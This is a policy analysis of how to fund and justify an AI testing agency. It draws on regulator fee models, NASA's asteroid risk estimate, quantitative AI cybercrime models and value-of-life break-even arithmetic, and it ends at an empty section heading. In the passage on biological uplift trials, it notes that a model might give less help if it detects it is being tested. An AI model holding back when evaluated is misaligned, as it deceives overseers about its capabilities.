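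Davis-Besse is good evidence that a regulator can care too much about a company's finances, but it is a weak argument against funding regulators through fees. The reactor would have owed its annual fee even during a short shutdown. The staff were worried about the owner's costs, and officials paid from general taxes can have the same worry.

Small companies have a stronger complaint. An hourly charge is the same for a start-up as for a giant, but the start-up has fewer sales to cover it. The NRC charges many small licensees lower annual fees, and in 2024 Congress ordered a reduced hourly rate for companies with advanced reactor designs, which came to less than half the normal rate. New York avoids most of the problem by charging only large developers. The drawback is that when a small company has a dangerous model, its competitors pay for the regulator's time, but that seems better than giving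 the company a reason to avoid the regulator.

An hourly charge would also be a bad way to fund the review of incident reports. A developer billed for every hour officials spent on its report might decide that a borderline incident did not need reporting. A fixed annual share avoids this because the company owes the same amount however many incidents it reports.

Fee funding cannot make an agency independent of the annual budget and also keep it under full legislative control, although supporters sometimes promise both. Congress still sets the NRC's budget every year, and the fees repay the Treasury. Legislators can therefore cut that budget or refuse an increase, and a continuing resolution can hold it at last year's level. If CAISI could spend its fees without an appropriation, as Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposes, legislators would lose the yearly decision that gives them most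 of their influence over an agency.

A dedicated fund does not guarantee steady funding. California would pay for four posts to enforce another AI law, AB 853, from a fund that holds penalties from consumer protection cases. The state lent $280 million from that fund to its General Fund over two years, with no mandatory repayment date. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee expects the fund's balance to fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million two years later. Penalties are also an awkward source of income for a safety regulator, because the money runs out if companies obey the law.

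Some safety work has no obvious customer to charge. Congress lets the NRC exclude certain activities from its fees, such as some international work, because current licensees should not have to pay for everything the agency does. CAISI's analysis of Chinese models is similar, since American developers could fairly object to paying for it and the Commerce Department would have trouble collecting fees from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. It would be sensible to charge developers for reviews of their own models and reports, and to use general taxes for analysis of foreign models and basic research.

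Fees also change who questions the budget. A committee that sees no cost to taxpayers has less reason to ask what a regulator achieves. The developers who pay the fees will ask, but they have more interest in keeping fees low than in making the regulator effective. New York's legislature could require the new office to include its staff numbers, charges and results in its annual report.

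## Estimating the risk itself: the asteroid survey and models of AI harm

One American safety programme began with an estimate of the risk. In 2003 scientists working for NASA estimated how many people asteroids would harm in an average year, how much of that risk a better search would remove, and what the search would cost. Two years later Congress adopted the target they recommended, but for years afterwards NASA did not have the money to meet it.

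### What the asteroid study estimated

NASA was already looking for asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which could disrupt the global climate. It spent about $3.5 million a year on this and aimed to find 90 per cent of them by the end of 2008. Astronomers had found about 60 per cent by 2003, according to a NASA release carried by Universe Today. NASA then had to decide whether to look for smaller ones.

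NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) multiplies how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth by how many people they would harm. An asteroid 125 metres wide, for example, would destroy everything within about 35 kilometres and kill about 45,000 people on average, an average that includes the many impacts in empty places. An asteroid of roughly this size hits about every 8,000 years, which works out at between five and six deaths a year.

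The team made separate estimates for land impacts, tsunamis and worldwide climate effects. It counted only asteroids that astronomers would probably not have found by 2008. The table adds up the team's central estimates by asteroid size.

| Diameter | Land impacts | Tsunamis | Climate effects | People affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 140 metres | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 140 to 900 metres | 18 | 140 | 0 | 158 |
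| Over 900 metres | 3 | 5 | 88 | 96 |
| All sizes | 51 | 156 | 88 | 295 |

NASA rounded the total to 300 casualties a year and gave a range of 81 to 1,105. Because asteroids over 140 metres accounted for most of the risk, the team recommended cataloguing 90 per cent of the hazardous ones above that size. It expected this to reduce casualties to fewer than 30 a year. The search would take 7 to 20 years, and the systems the team priced would cost between $236 million and $397 million.

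The word "casualties" is misleading here because, for tsunamis, the team counted everyone living in the flooded area as a stand-in for property damage. The team thought perhaps a tenth of them would die. On that assumption, the central estimate is about 155 deaths a year, roughly half the headline figure.

The average also doesn't show how rare these events are. The team estimates that an asteroid hits land and kills someone about once in 1,500 years, so a committee that funded the search would almost certainly see no deaths with or without it. But the committee could check the search's progress, because astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist and count how many they have found.

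The team treated the risk from an asteroid as removed once astronomers knew its orbit, because nearly all asteroids turn out to be on course to miss Earth, and a long warning would give governments time to deal with any that would hit. A flaw in an AI model, however, remains dangerous until somebody fixes it, even after a tester has found it.

### A target without the money

The team's first recommendation was that future search goals should state how much statistical risk they would eliminate. Congress instead chose a target that was easier to count. In the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, it required the agency to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide within 15 years, by the end of 2020. This target is a proxy, but the team had worked out how much risk it represented, which NIST has not done for the number of reports CAISI publishes.

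The size and percentage in the law match the study's, so the estimate very probably shaped the mandate. It had much less effect on the budget. According to Universe Today, NASA had described the findings as preliminary when it released them, and in 2007 it told Congress that it could not afford to start a new survey. Its asteroid search still received only about $4 million in 2009, while the cheapest system in the study would have cost an average of about $12 million a year over 20 years.

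Funding then rose to about $40 million by 2014. During those years the Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and in February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured more than 1,000 people. Neither changed the 2003 estimate much, and the Chelyabinsk object was far too small to count towards the target.

By the 2020 deadline, astronomers had found only about 40 per cent of the asteroids. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New report assesses status of detecting near-Earth asteroids* describes a later review that also supported the 140-metre size target. In 2022 the administration proposed cutting the next budget for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for the search, to about $40 million, which delayed its launch by two years, to 2028. Later that year NASA approved the telescope at a cost of $1.2 billion.

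A favourable risk estimate did not protect the asteroid search from NASA's other priorities. Funding may have been weak partly because the benefits are spread around the world. Americans were less than 5 per cent of the world's population in 2003, so their share of the 300 casualties a year would be about 14. Another reason may be that nobody could point to a victim.

### How to turn an AI attack into a number

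An AI risk model starts with a description of how harm could happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the steps that could lead to six kinds of catastrophe, including biological weapons and loss of control, but does not assign probabilities. Readers can use these descriptions to see where a safeguard might interrupt the steps, but not to estimate how much safer people would be as a result.

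Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to add the numbers. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They first use past cases, security data and expert review to estimate each quantity for attackers without AI, then estimate it again for attackers who have AI. The difference, which they call uplift, is the harm that AI adds.

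A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It broke each one into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. In one scenario, criminals use ransomware to lock or steal the data of a small or medium-sized company and demand payment. The middle column of the table shows the study's step probabilities for this scenario, as reproduced in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The last column uses made-up numbers to illustrate what would happen if AI helped with two of the steps.

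| Step, if all earlier steps worked | Chance of success | Illustration with more AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Research the target | 100% | 100% |
| Get into the network | 60% | 75% |
| Run malicious software | 50% | 70% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 70% |
| Move to other computers | 65% | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 85% |
| Lock files and demand payment | 80% | 80% |
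| Whole attack | 8.4% | 14.6% |

The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step. In the illustration, moderate help with two steps raises it by about three-quarters. The model also shows which steps limit the attacker. If one step had a 1 per cent chance of success, the attack would still have only a 1 per cent chance even if every other step were certain to succeed.

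Nobody can look up how much an AI model raises each probability, so Murray and colleagues linked the probabilities to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They used Cybench, a collection of hacking-contest tasks, and BountyBench, which tests models on real security flaws. An expert estimates how likely an attacker would be to complete each step using a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

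For the ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess and a range for every quantity, in two rounds with a discussion in between. This is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. A computer then picked a value from each range, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times. The spread of the results gives the range for expected harm.

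AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It seemed to help most with getting into a network, running malicious software and causing the final damage. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Their estimates also diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The range of estimates is therefore widest for the most capable models, which matter most to a government deciding whether to expand its testing.

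Consulting nine experts for one scenario is a lot of work, so the researchers also asked language models to play the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their quantity estimates were usually lower and their answers expressed more certainty. One human expert checked the models' figures for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right because only one human panel has estimated the uplift, and for only one scenario.

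### Expected harm as a common threshold

AI companies have published thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, but these are hard to compare. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model adds. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its formal thresholds in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit for cyber and biological risks.

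Their cyber model starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divides that total among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 per cent success rate and $4 million of damage per success, which comes to $100 billion.

They then add a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They assume that public access to it would lead to 10 per cent more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60 per cent of the extra attempts would succeed:

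5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60 per cent figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, used by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. The step-by-step method in the table above gave 8.4 per cent. Anterola and colleagues treat these as two estimates of the same quantity and acknowledge they have not explained the sevenfold difference. At 8.4 per cent, the extra harm would be about $1.7 billion.

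The calculation also counts only extra attacks. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts used the model and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, that would add another $20 billion. A committee that saw only the $12 billion figure would not know how much the estimate depended on who used the model.

Across all ten types of attack, public access to the AI model adds an estimated $67.9 billion in harm a year. Nearly three-quarters of this comes from phishing and other common, mostly low-skill crimes. The estimate includes no benefit to defenders from AI, and it depends heavily on how people get access to the AI model.

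| Access to the model | Added harm per year | Range from the baseline alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access through the company | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

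Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure that California and New York use in defining catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident and much of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes. Safeguards would have to block about 98.5 per cent of the harm from public access to bring it below $1 billion. In the model, the harm from vetted access is well below $1 billion, but the figures for how well vetting works are the researchers' guesses.

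They do not base their proposed threshold on the dollar figures, so it would still make sense if the $67.9 billion figure were far off. Under the lowest threshold, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack more than zero times, after allowing for chance. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the first models to do so.

The same approach does not yet produce a usable number for biology. The model divides a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. AI already helps a lot with finding information, but no good test measures how much it helps with releasing a weapon. There are also almost no past attacks from which to estimate how often people try or succeed.

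The available results are mixed. In a 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND, teams with an AI model did not produce significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a planning task as people without it, and people using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. But Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and a model might also give less help if it detects that it is being tested.

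For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues estimate the rate of progress but not the harm. Their threshold is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months, and they estimate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the usual rate. A committee could track that figure, but it would not measure how much danger faster progress creates.

### Why AI is harder than asteroids

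Astronomers can count asteroids, and the 2003 team compared several independent estimates of their number, which mostly agreed to within a factor of about two. The team could use what scientists had learned from nuclear explosions to estimate damage on land. It also estimated the risk from long-period comets, which it left out of the search, at about 1 per cent of the risk from asteroids.

Parts of the asteroid estimate were still very uncertain. The estimate for climate effects ranged from 3 to 695 deaths a year, because nobody knew how large an impact would have to be to disrupt the whole planet's climate. The range for AI-enabled cybercrime is much narrower, at tenfold, but Anterola and colleagues vary only the baseline cost of cybercrime, not the number of extra attacks, the success rate or the strength of safeguards. Varying those too would probably give a much wider range, so a committee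 should not take a narrow range as a sign of a better estimate.

A model of AI risk also has to predict how people will adapt, whereas an asteroid doesn't change course because someone is looking for it. If a company blocks criminals from using its AI model, some will switch to another company's. Defenders adapt too, and may use the same AI to fix flaws faster.

The AI systems being modelled also change quickly, whereas the orbits in an asteroid catalogue stay useful for decades. Murray and colleagues linked their estimates to Cybench in December 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because leading models could solve about 93 per cent of its tasks, leaving little room to measure further progress.

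*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that an analyst must be able to list every possible disaster before giving each a probability, and some AI disasters may be ones that nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that the worst event they have seen is about as bad as things can get. Adding up nine cyber scenarios, however carefully, therefore does not give the total risk from AI.

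One proposal is to have a group keep inventing detailed disasters while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. There is a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind direction. Dividing the work this way would probably make the list of scenarios longer and better, but the underwriters would still have no record of past AI disasters to guide them.

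The modellers accept that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that an explicit number is easier to criticise than a word such as "significant". Two experts who both call a risk significant may not realise that one means a 10 per cent increase in attacks and the other a tenfold increase. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses barely change, people can see that something is wrong with the model.

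This is a good reply for cybercrime, where analysts can compare the prediction with actual losses, though losses could stay flat because better defences had cancelled out AI's effect. For a biological attack that happens once in decades, or never, analysts may not be able to use the record to correct a bad estimate in time to matter. Experts can still identify where they disagree and argue about individual steps, but that is a much weaker check.

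### What a testing agency would need

A testing agency could use this method to estimate how much harm its work prevents, but it would need good data on the harm that already occurs. Police reports alone are a poor guide, because the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, a small fraction of the $500 billion worldwide estimate. Insurance claims, records of ransom payments and surveys of victims would help, as would the incident reports that companies must now file under some AI laws.

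The agency would also need to run its tests enough times to narrow its estimate of the harm. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 3 to 56 per cent, so the extra harm from ransomware against large companies could be between about $0.6 billion and $11 billion. If the model had succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts, the range would narrow to about $2.5 billion to $5.8 billion. At 100 million tokens an attempt and $5 per million tokens, 100 attempts would cost about $50,000. The agency would have to fix the token limit in advance, because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens.

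Information about safeguards would be harder to get. The agency would have to know how often banned users get through a company's identity checks, how often people get around its filters, and how well it protects the model from theft. The EU's AI Office may be better able to make the estimate than CAISI or the UK institute because it can demand documents.

Besides counting the flaws that developers fixed, the agency would need to record when it told the developer about each one, when the developer fixed it and whether the developer already knew about it.

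Suppose public access to a model would add $10 billion of harm a year, with an expert range of $1 billion to $30 billion. The agency finds a flaw, and fixing it prevents 5 per cent of that harm. The developer would otherwise have found the flaw two months later, and half of the criminals who lost access would have switched to another model. The estimated harm avoided is:

$10 billion × 0.05 × 2/12 × 0.5 = about $42 million

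The experts' range would give an estimate of about $4 million to $125 million. The agency should publish the range and the assumptions, because the estimate would fall to zero if the developer had been about to fix the flaw anyway. An outside panel should supply the probabilities, because an agency that calculates the benefits of its own work has a reason to overstate them.

An AI agency would not have to repeat the whole risk estimate every year. After a study showed how much of the risk a given share of asteroids represented, Congress asked NASA to find that share. An AI agency could likewise use a risk model to choose a target, such as the share of leading models whose safeguards pass an independent test of a set difficulty, and then report progress towards it. The target would need revising far more often than the 140-metre size threshold for asteroids did, perhaps every year. Cybercrime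 is the best place to start, because losses would show fairly soon if the model was badly wrong. For biological weapons, the agency could report how much AI helps with each stage, without combining the results into a total, until there are better tests of the later stages.

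## Putting a money value on a lower chance of disaster

A committee that knew how much harm a testing centre prevents would still have to put a dollar value on the deaths avoided. US agencies have a standard method for this, which they use in areas such as road safety, and the arithmetic is the same for AI.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a new crash barrier lowers the yearly chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers. On average it prevents one death a year, though nobody can know whose. If each driver would pay $142 for the extra safety, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death. Analysts call this amount the value of a statistical life.

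The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses that use 2025 prices. Its method dates from *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which set the value at $9.1 million for 2012. According to *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, the increase since then reflects higher prices and real incomes.

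Economists often use wages to estimate how much people value a lower risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,420 a year to take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they are valuing a statistical life at $14.2 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not the sum for which someone would agree to die. It becomes less reliable when analysts apply it to very large risks.

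Agencies can also disagree about whether to value some people's risk differently. In 2023, the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult figure for children. The economist Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach, as quoted in a Federal Register notice (2026). For AI disasters, a factor of two matters little compared with the uncertainty about the risk.

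### What $16 million would have to achieve

The basic formula for the benefit of a safety programme is:

yearly benefit = reduction in the yearly probability × loss if the event occurs

For example, cutting the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 5 to 4 per cent a year is worth $10 million a year. Break-even analysis uses the same formula to find the reduction at which the benefit equals the cost:

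reduction needed = yearly cost ÷ loss if the event occurs

Guidance from the NRC, the nuclear regulator, gives the example of a water-quality rule that costs $105 million a year. An official who cannot put a price on cleaner rivers can still ask whether they are worth at least that much.

NIST has requested $16.053 million more for CAISI. The increase would break even if it lowered the annual chance of a $1 billion loss, the damage level in California's definition of catastrophic risk, by 1.6 percentage points. The definition also covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, as Anterola and colleagues note. At DOT's value of $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths come to $710 million, which is roughly similar to the $1 billion damage level.

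| Loss if the event occurs | Money value | Cut in yearly probability needed | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | $710 million | 2.3 percentage points | 1 in 44 |
| Damage of $1 billion | $1 billion | 1.6 points | 1 in 62 |
| 1,000 deaths | $14.2 billion | 0.11 points | 1 in 885 |
| Damage of $100 billion | $100 billion | 0.016 points | 1 in 6,200 |
| One million deaths | $14.2 trillion | 0.00011 points | 1 in 885,000 |

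The rows for deaths leave out injuries and damage to the economy, so they overstate the reduction needed.

A committee can use these figures to reject some arguments for the money. If the chance of a $1 billion AI disaster is only 1 per cent a year, eliminating it would be worth $10 million, which is less than the increase. If the chance is 10 per cent, CAISI would have to cut it by about a sixth to justify the increase, which is a lot to expect from one testing centre. The increase is much easier to justify for a $100 billion disaster, because even at a 1 per cent annual chance, CAISI would need to cut that chance by less than a sixtieth.

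The benefits of making different kinds of disaster less likely also add up. Suppose the extra money lowered the chance of a $1 billion event by 0.5 percentage points, of a $100 billion event by 0.005 percentage points, and of an event with a million deaths by 1 in 2 million. None of these reductions would justify the increase alone, but together they would be worth about $17 million.

The increase may be easiest to justify as a way to reduce everyday crime. Anterola and colleagues attributed $67.9 billion in yearly cybercrime to public access to one AI model. CAISI would cover the increase by preventing one part in 4,200 of that harm. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, CAISI would need to prevent only about 2.4 per cent of the actual harm.

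The calculation does not show that CAISI would achieve any of these reductions, or that it would do so more cheaply than another programme. Each budget increase also needs its own calculation. Going from the administration's $27 million to the Institute for Progress's $84 million would cost another $57 million a year, which would have to cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by a further 5.7 percentage points to break even, even though the first $27 million had presumably paid for the most useful tests.

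### What federal guidance asks for

OMB, the White House budget office, sets rules for this kind of analysis of federal spending programmes in *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992). The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023, and OMB's director, Russell Vought, reinstated it 17 months later in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

An agency that sends OMB a cost-benefit analysis to support a budget request must follow OMB's circular. Under both the circular and the UK's Green Book, officials should compare alternatives and may include benefits they cannot value in money. NIST may have given OMB an analysis of this kind, but its submission to Congress does not include one.

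Under the circular, the main calculation should count only benefits to US citizens, with effects abroad reported separately. This would make it harder for CAISI to break even. If a quarter of the damage from a $1 billion cyberattack fell on Americans, CAISI would have to lower the attack's probability by 6.4 percentage points instead of 1.6.

The other rule requires analysts to discount later benefits by 7 per cent a year after inflation, so a dollar of benefit in ten years counts as about 51 cents today. If this year's testing prevented harm ten years from now, the reduction needed would roughly double, to 3.2 points. OMB updates some of its other rates every year, but its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) states that the new rates do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

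Under the circular, agencies should also plan regular evaluations of results, and discuss what earlier evaluations found when they ask for more money. A committee could reasonably ask NIST for such findings before approving a larger CAISI, even if nobody can estimate the probabilities.

Circular A-4, a separate document, covers regulations, so it would apply if an agency wrote rules requiring companies to test their models. In it, OMB recommends break-even analysis, which it calls threshold analysis, when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit. OMB treats the result as an aid to judgement and does not set a minimum that a rule must reach.

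The current A-4 is also an old version, the 2003 text, which the Trump administration brought back in early 2025 when it withdrew the 2023 revision. That revision, described in Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, had lowered the discount rate and counted the global effects of climate change. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) points out that these changes generally strengthened the case for regulation.

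Officials may not act on the results even when they have guidance. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, complain that the administration has told agencies to repeal rules that no statute requires, whatever their costs and benefits. Their complaint is about regulation, but an agency preparing a budget request may also doubt that a careful estimate of benefits would help it much.

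### A case that leaves out future generations

Some people argue for far more spending on catastrophe prevention because human extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. This argument comes from longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think the argument goes too far, because if trillions of future lives count fully, governments should keep reducing the risk of extinction "even at extreme cost to the present generation". They conclude that democratic governments cannot base their catastrophe policy on this argument.

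Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the people alive today, justifies governments spending much more to lower the chance of disaster, even without longtermism. They also think longtermists should want governments to adopt a policy based on cost-benefit analysis.

DOT's figure produces very large sums when applied to the whole US population of about 340 million. A programme that lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth $4.8 trillion. Lowering the chance by one in a million would be worth $4.8 billion, or about 300 years of the CAISI increase.

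Leaving out distant generations also fits official practice, because at OMB's 7 per cent discount rate a dollar of benefit in 100 years counts as about a tenth of a cent today. An advocate can therefore use this argument with a committee that has no interest in longtermism. But the advocate still has to show that a programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and finding such a programme is much harder than valuing the reduction.

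### Charles Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, tries to calculate the best amount for society to spend. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit the deaths, although he does not claim that this was the right amount.

Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people might be willing to spend 5 to 10 per cent of their income every year to eliminate it.

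In the model, there is a single moment of danger, ten years from now in the baseline, when AI may kill everyone. Until then people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it. The best amount is where the last dollar does equal good in both uses. At that point:

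spending on risk ÷ consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption, so $10 million becomes about 180 times what the average American consumed in 2023. Jones first tries cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 per cent for the risk, which give 0.01 × 1 per cent × 180 = 1.8 per cent.

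In the full model's baseline, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything to reduce it. No amount of spending can lower it below 0.5 per cent, and spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 per cent. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
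| Initial risk of 2 per cent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year of GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |
| New calculation: initial risk of 0.5 per cent, and a year of GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 0 | 0.50 |

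The last row uses two less favourable assumptions together in Jones's equation. With either one alone, the best amount to spend is still above 7 per cent of GDP. With both, the first dollar brings only 68 cents of benefit, so society should spend nothing.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random assumptions, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in almost all the others. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, or 18,000 times the increase NIST wants for CAISI. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give the exact right number.

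### Checking the 15.8 per cent by hand

The baseline result does not seem to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the cost is about four times the benefit. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8 per cent of that for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but seems to subtract only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar spent in the baseline brings 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount also falls to zero in the table's other rows, except the one that includes a future generation, where it falls to 4.9 per cent.

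Assuming a higher initial risk would again produce large spending figures. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With an initial risk of 5 per cent, the corrected baseline gives spending of 8.3 per cent of GDP a year. However, the researchers may have been thinking of a period longer than ten years.

The correction is also of little use for judging small programmes. In the full model, Jones assumes how much risk a whole year of GDP would remove, but the first few million dollars could fund unusually good opportunities. His rough three-number calculation does not need that assumption. A tenth of its result is 0.18 per cent of GDP, or about $50 billion a year, still thousands of times CAISI's budget.

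The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the claim that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified under most assumptions. An advocate should check the units before quoting the figure to a committee.

### Nobody has measured what a dollar removes

The effect of the spending is the weakest number in all these calculations. Jones has no data on it, so in his simulations spending a year's GDP eliminates anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the removable risk. Gan's model of safety research depends on a similar assumption. The effect could even be negative, because some safety research also helps companies build more capable models.

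A committee that refuses the money is also guessing, because it assumes that the testing would reduce risk by less than the break-even amount. Break-even analysis makes the guess easier. An expert who cannot say whether CAISI would lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.01 or 0.5 percentage points can still say that the reduction would be less than 1.6 points. If most experts also thought that CAISI would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.016 points, the committee would have a reason to fund it.

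The calculation is only as good as the experts' judgement. If their estimates fall on both sides of the break-even figure, it cannot show whether the request is worth its cost, and the committee might do better to fund part of the request and ask for evidence of results.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

At DOT's value, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth about $4.8 quadrillion, so the CAISI increase would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of everyone dying by 1 in 300 million. A $16 million poster campaign about the dangers of AI would break even at the same reduction, and nobody could prove that the posters had a smaller effect than that. Almost any programme can pass this test, so it does not help a committee choose between them.

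Defenders of catastrophe spending can reply that the danger is not tiny. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would be far larger than many risks that governments already spend money on. This is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it does not fix the calculation for a single small programme, which depends on how much the programme changes the risk, not on how large the risk is.

They can also point out that road safety depends on tiny probabilities. A crash barrier may lower each driver's risk by only 1 in 100,000, but with enough barriers and drivers, the difference appears in the accident statistics, and officials can correct a bad estimate. Officials have no such statistics for checking an estimate of extinction risk.

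A committee can deal with most of this problem by leaving out the largest losses at first. If CAISI's funding increase looks worthwhile just for reducing cybercrime and the risk of $100 billion disasters, the committee doesn't need to decide how to value extinction. If the increase looks worthwhile only because it might prevent extinction, the committee should want a detailed account of how a test result would lead someone to prevent it. It should also compare the increase with other programmes said to reduce the same risk, a comparison in which the poster campaign would probably do badly.

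### The value of a test when someone else decides

CAISI has no say over releases, so its tests are useful only for informing other people's decisions. Economists estimate the value of information by asking how much it would improve people's decisions.

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $1 billion of damage. Delaying its release to find and fix the flaw would cost $100 million. Without a test, releasing the model is the better choice, because the expected damage is $50 million. With a perfect test, the company would delay only if there was a flaw, at an expected cost of $5 million. The test would therefore be worth $45 million.

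| Quality of the test and the company's response | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| Perfect test, company always acts | $45 million |
| Test finds 60 per cent of flaws, company always acts | $27 million |
| Test also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe models | $17.5 million |
| Same test, company acts on half the warnings | $8.8 million |
| Company never acts | $0 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much a test's value depends on whether the company acts on the warnings. A test would be worth more than the roughly $4 million that each extra CAISI report would cost in 2027 even if the company ignored half the warnings, but it would be worth nothing if the company ignored them all. A committee might gain more from a law requiring companies to respond to serious findings than from more tests.

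A reassuring result can also be valuable. If the chance of a flaw were 20 per cent, the expected damage would be $200 million, and without more information the company should delay the release. A perfect test would let it release the model in the 80 per cent of cases where there was no flaw, saving $80 million on average. So a report that finds a model harmless is useful only if someone would otherwise have held the model back.

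Testing can also improve Congress's decisions. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend can be zero or trillions of dollars, depending on the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it. If CAISI's extra work gave Congress even a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding a $50 billion mistake, that chance alone would be worth $50 million. But Congress would have to see the results, and CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June.

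### Work that companies would have done anyway

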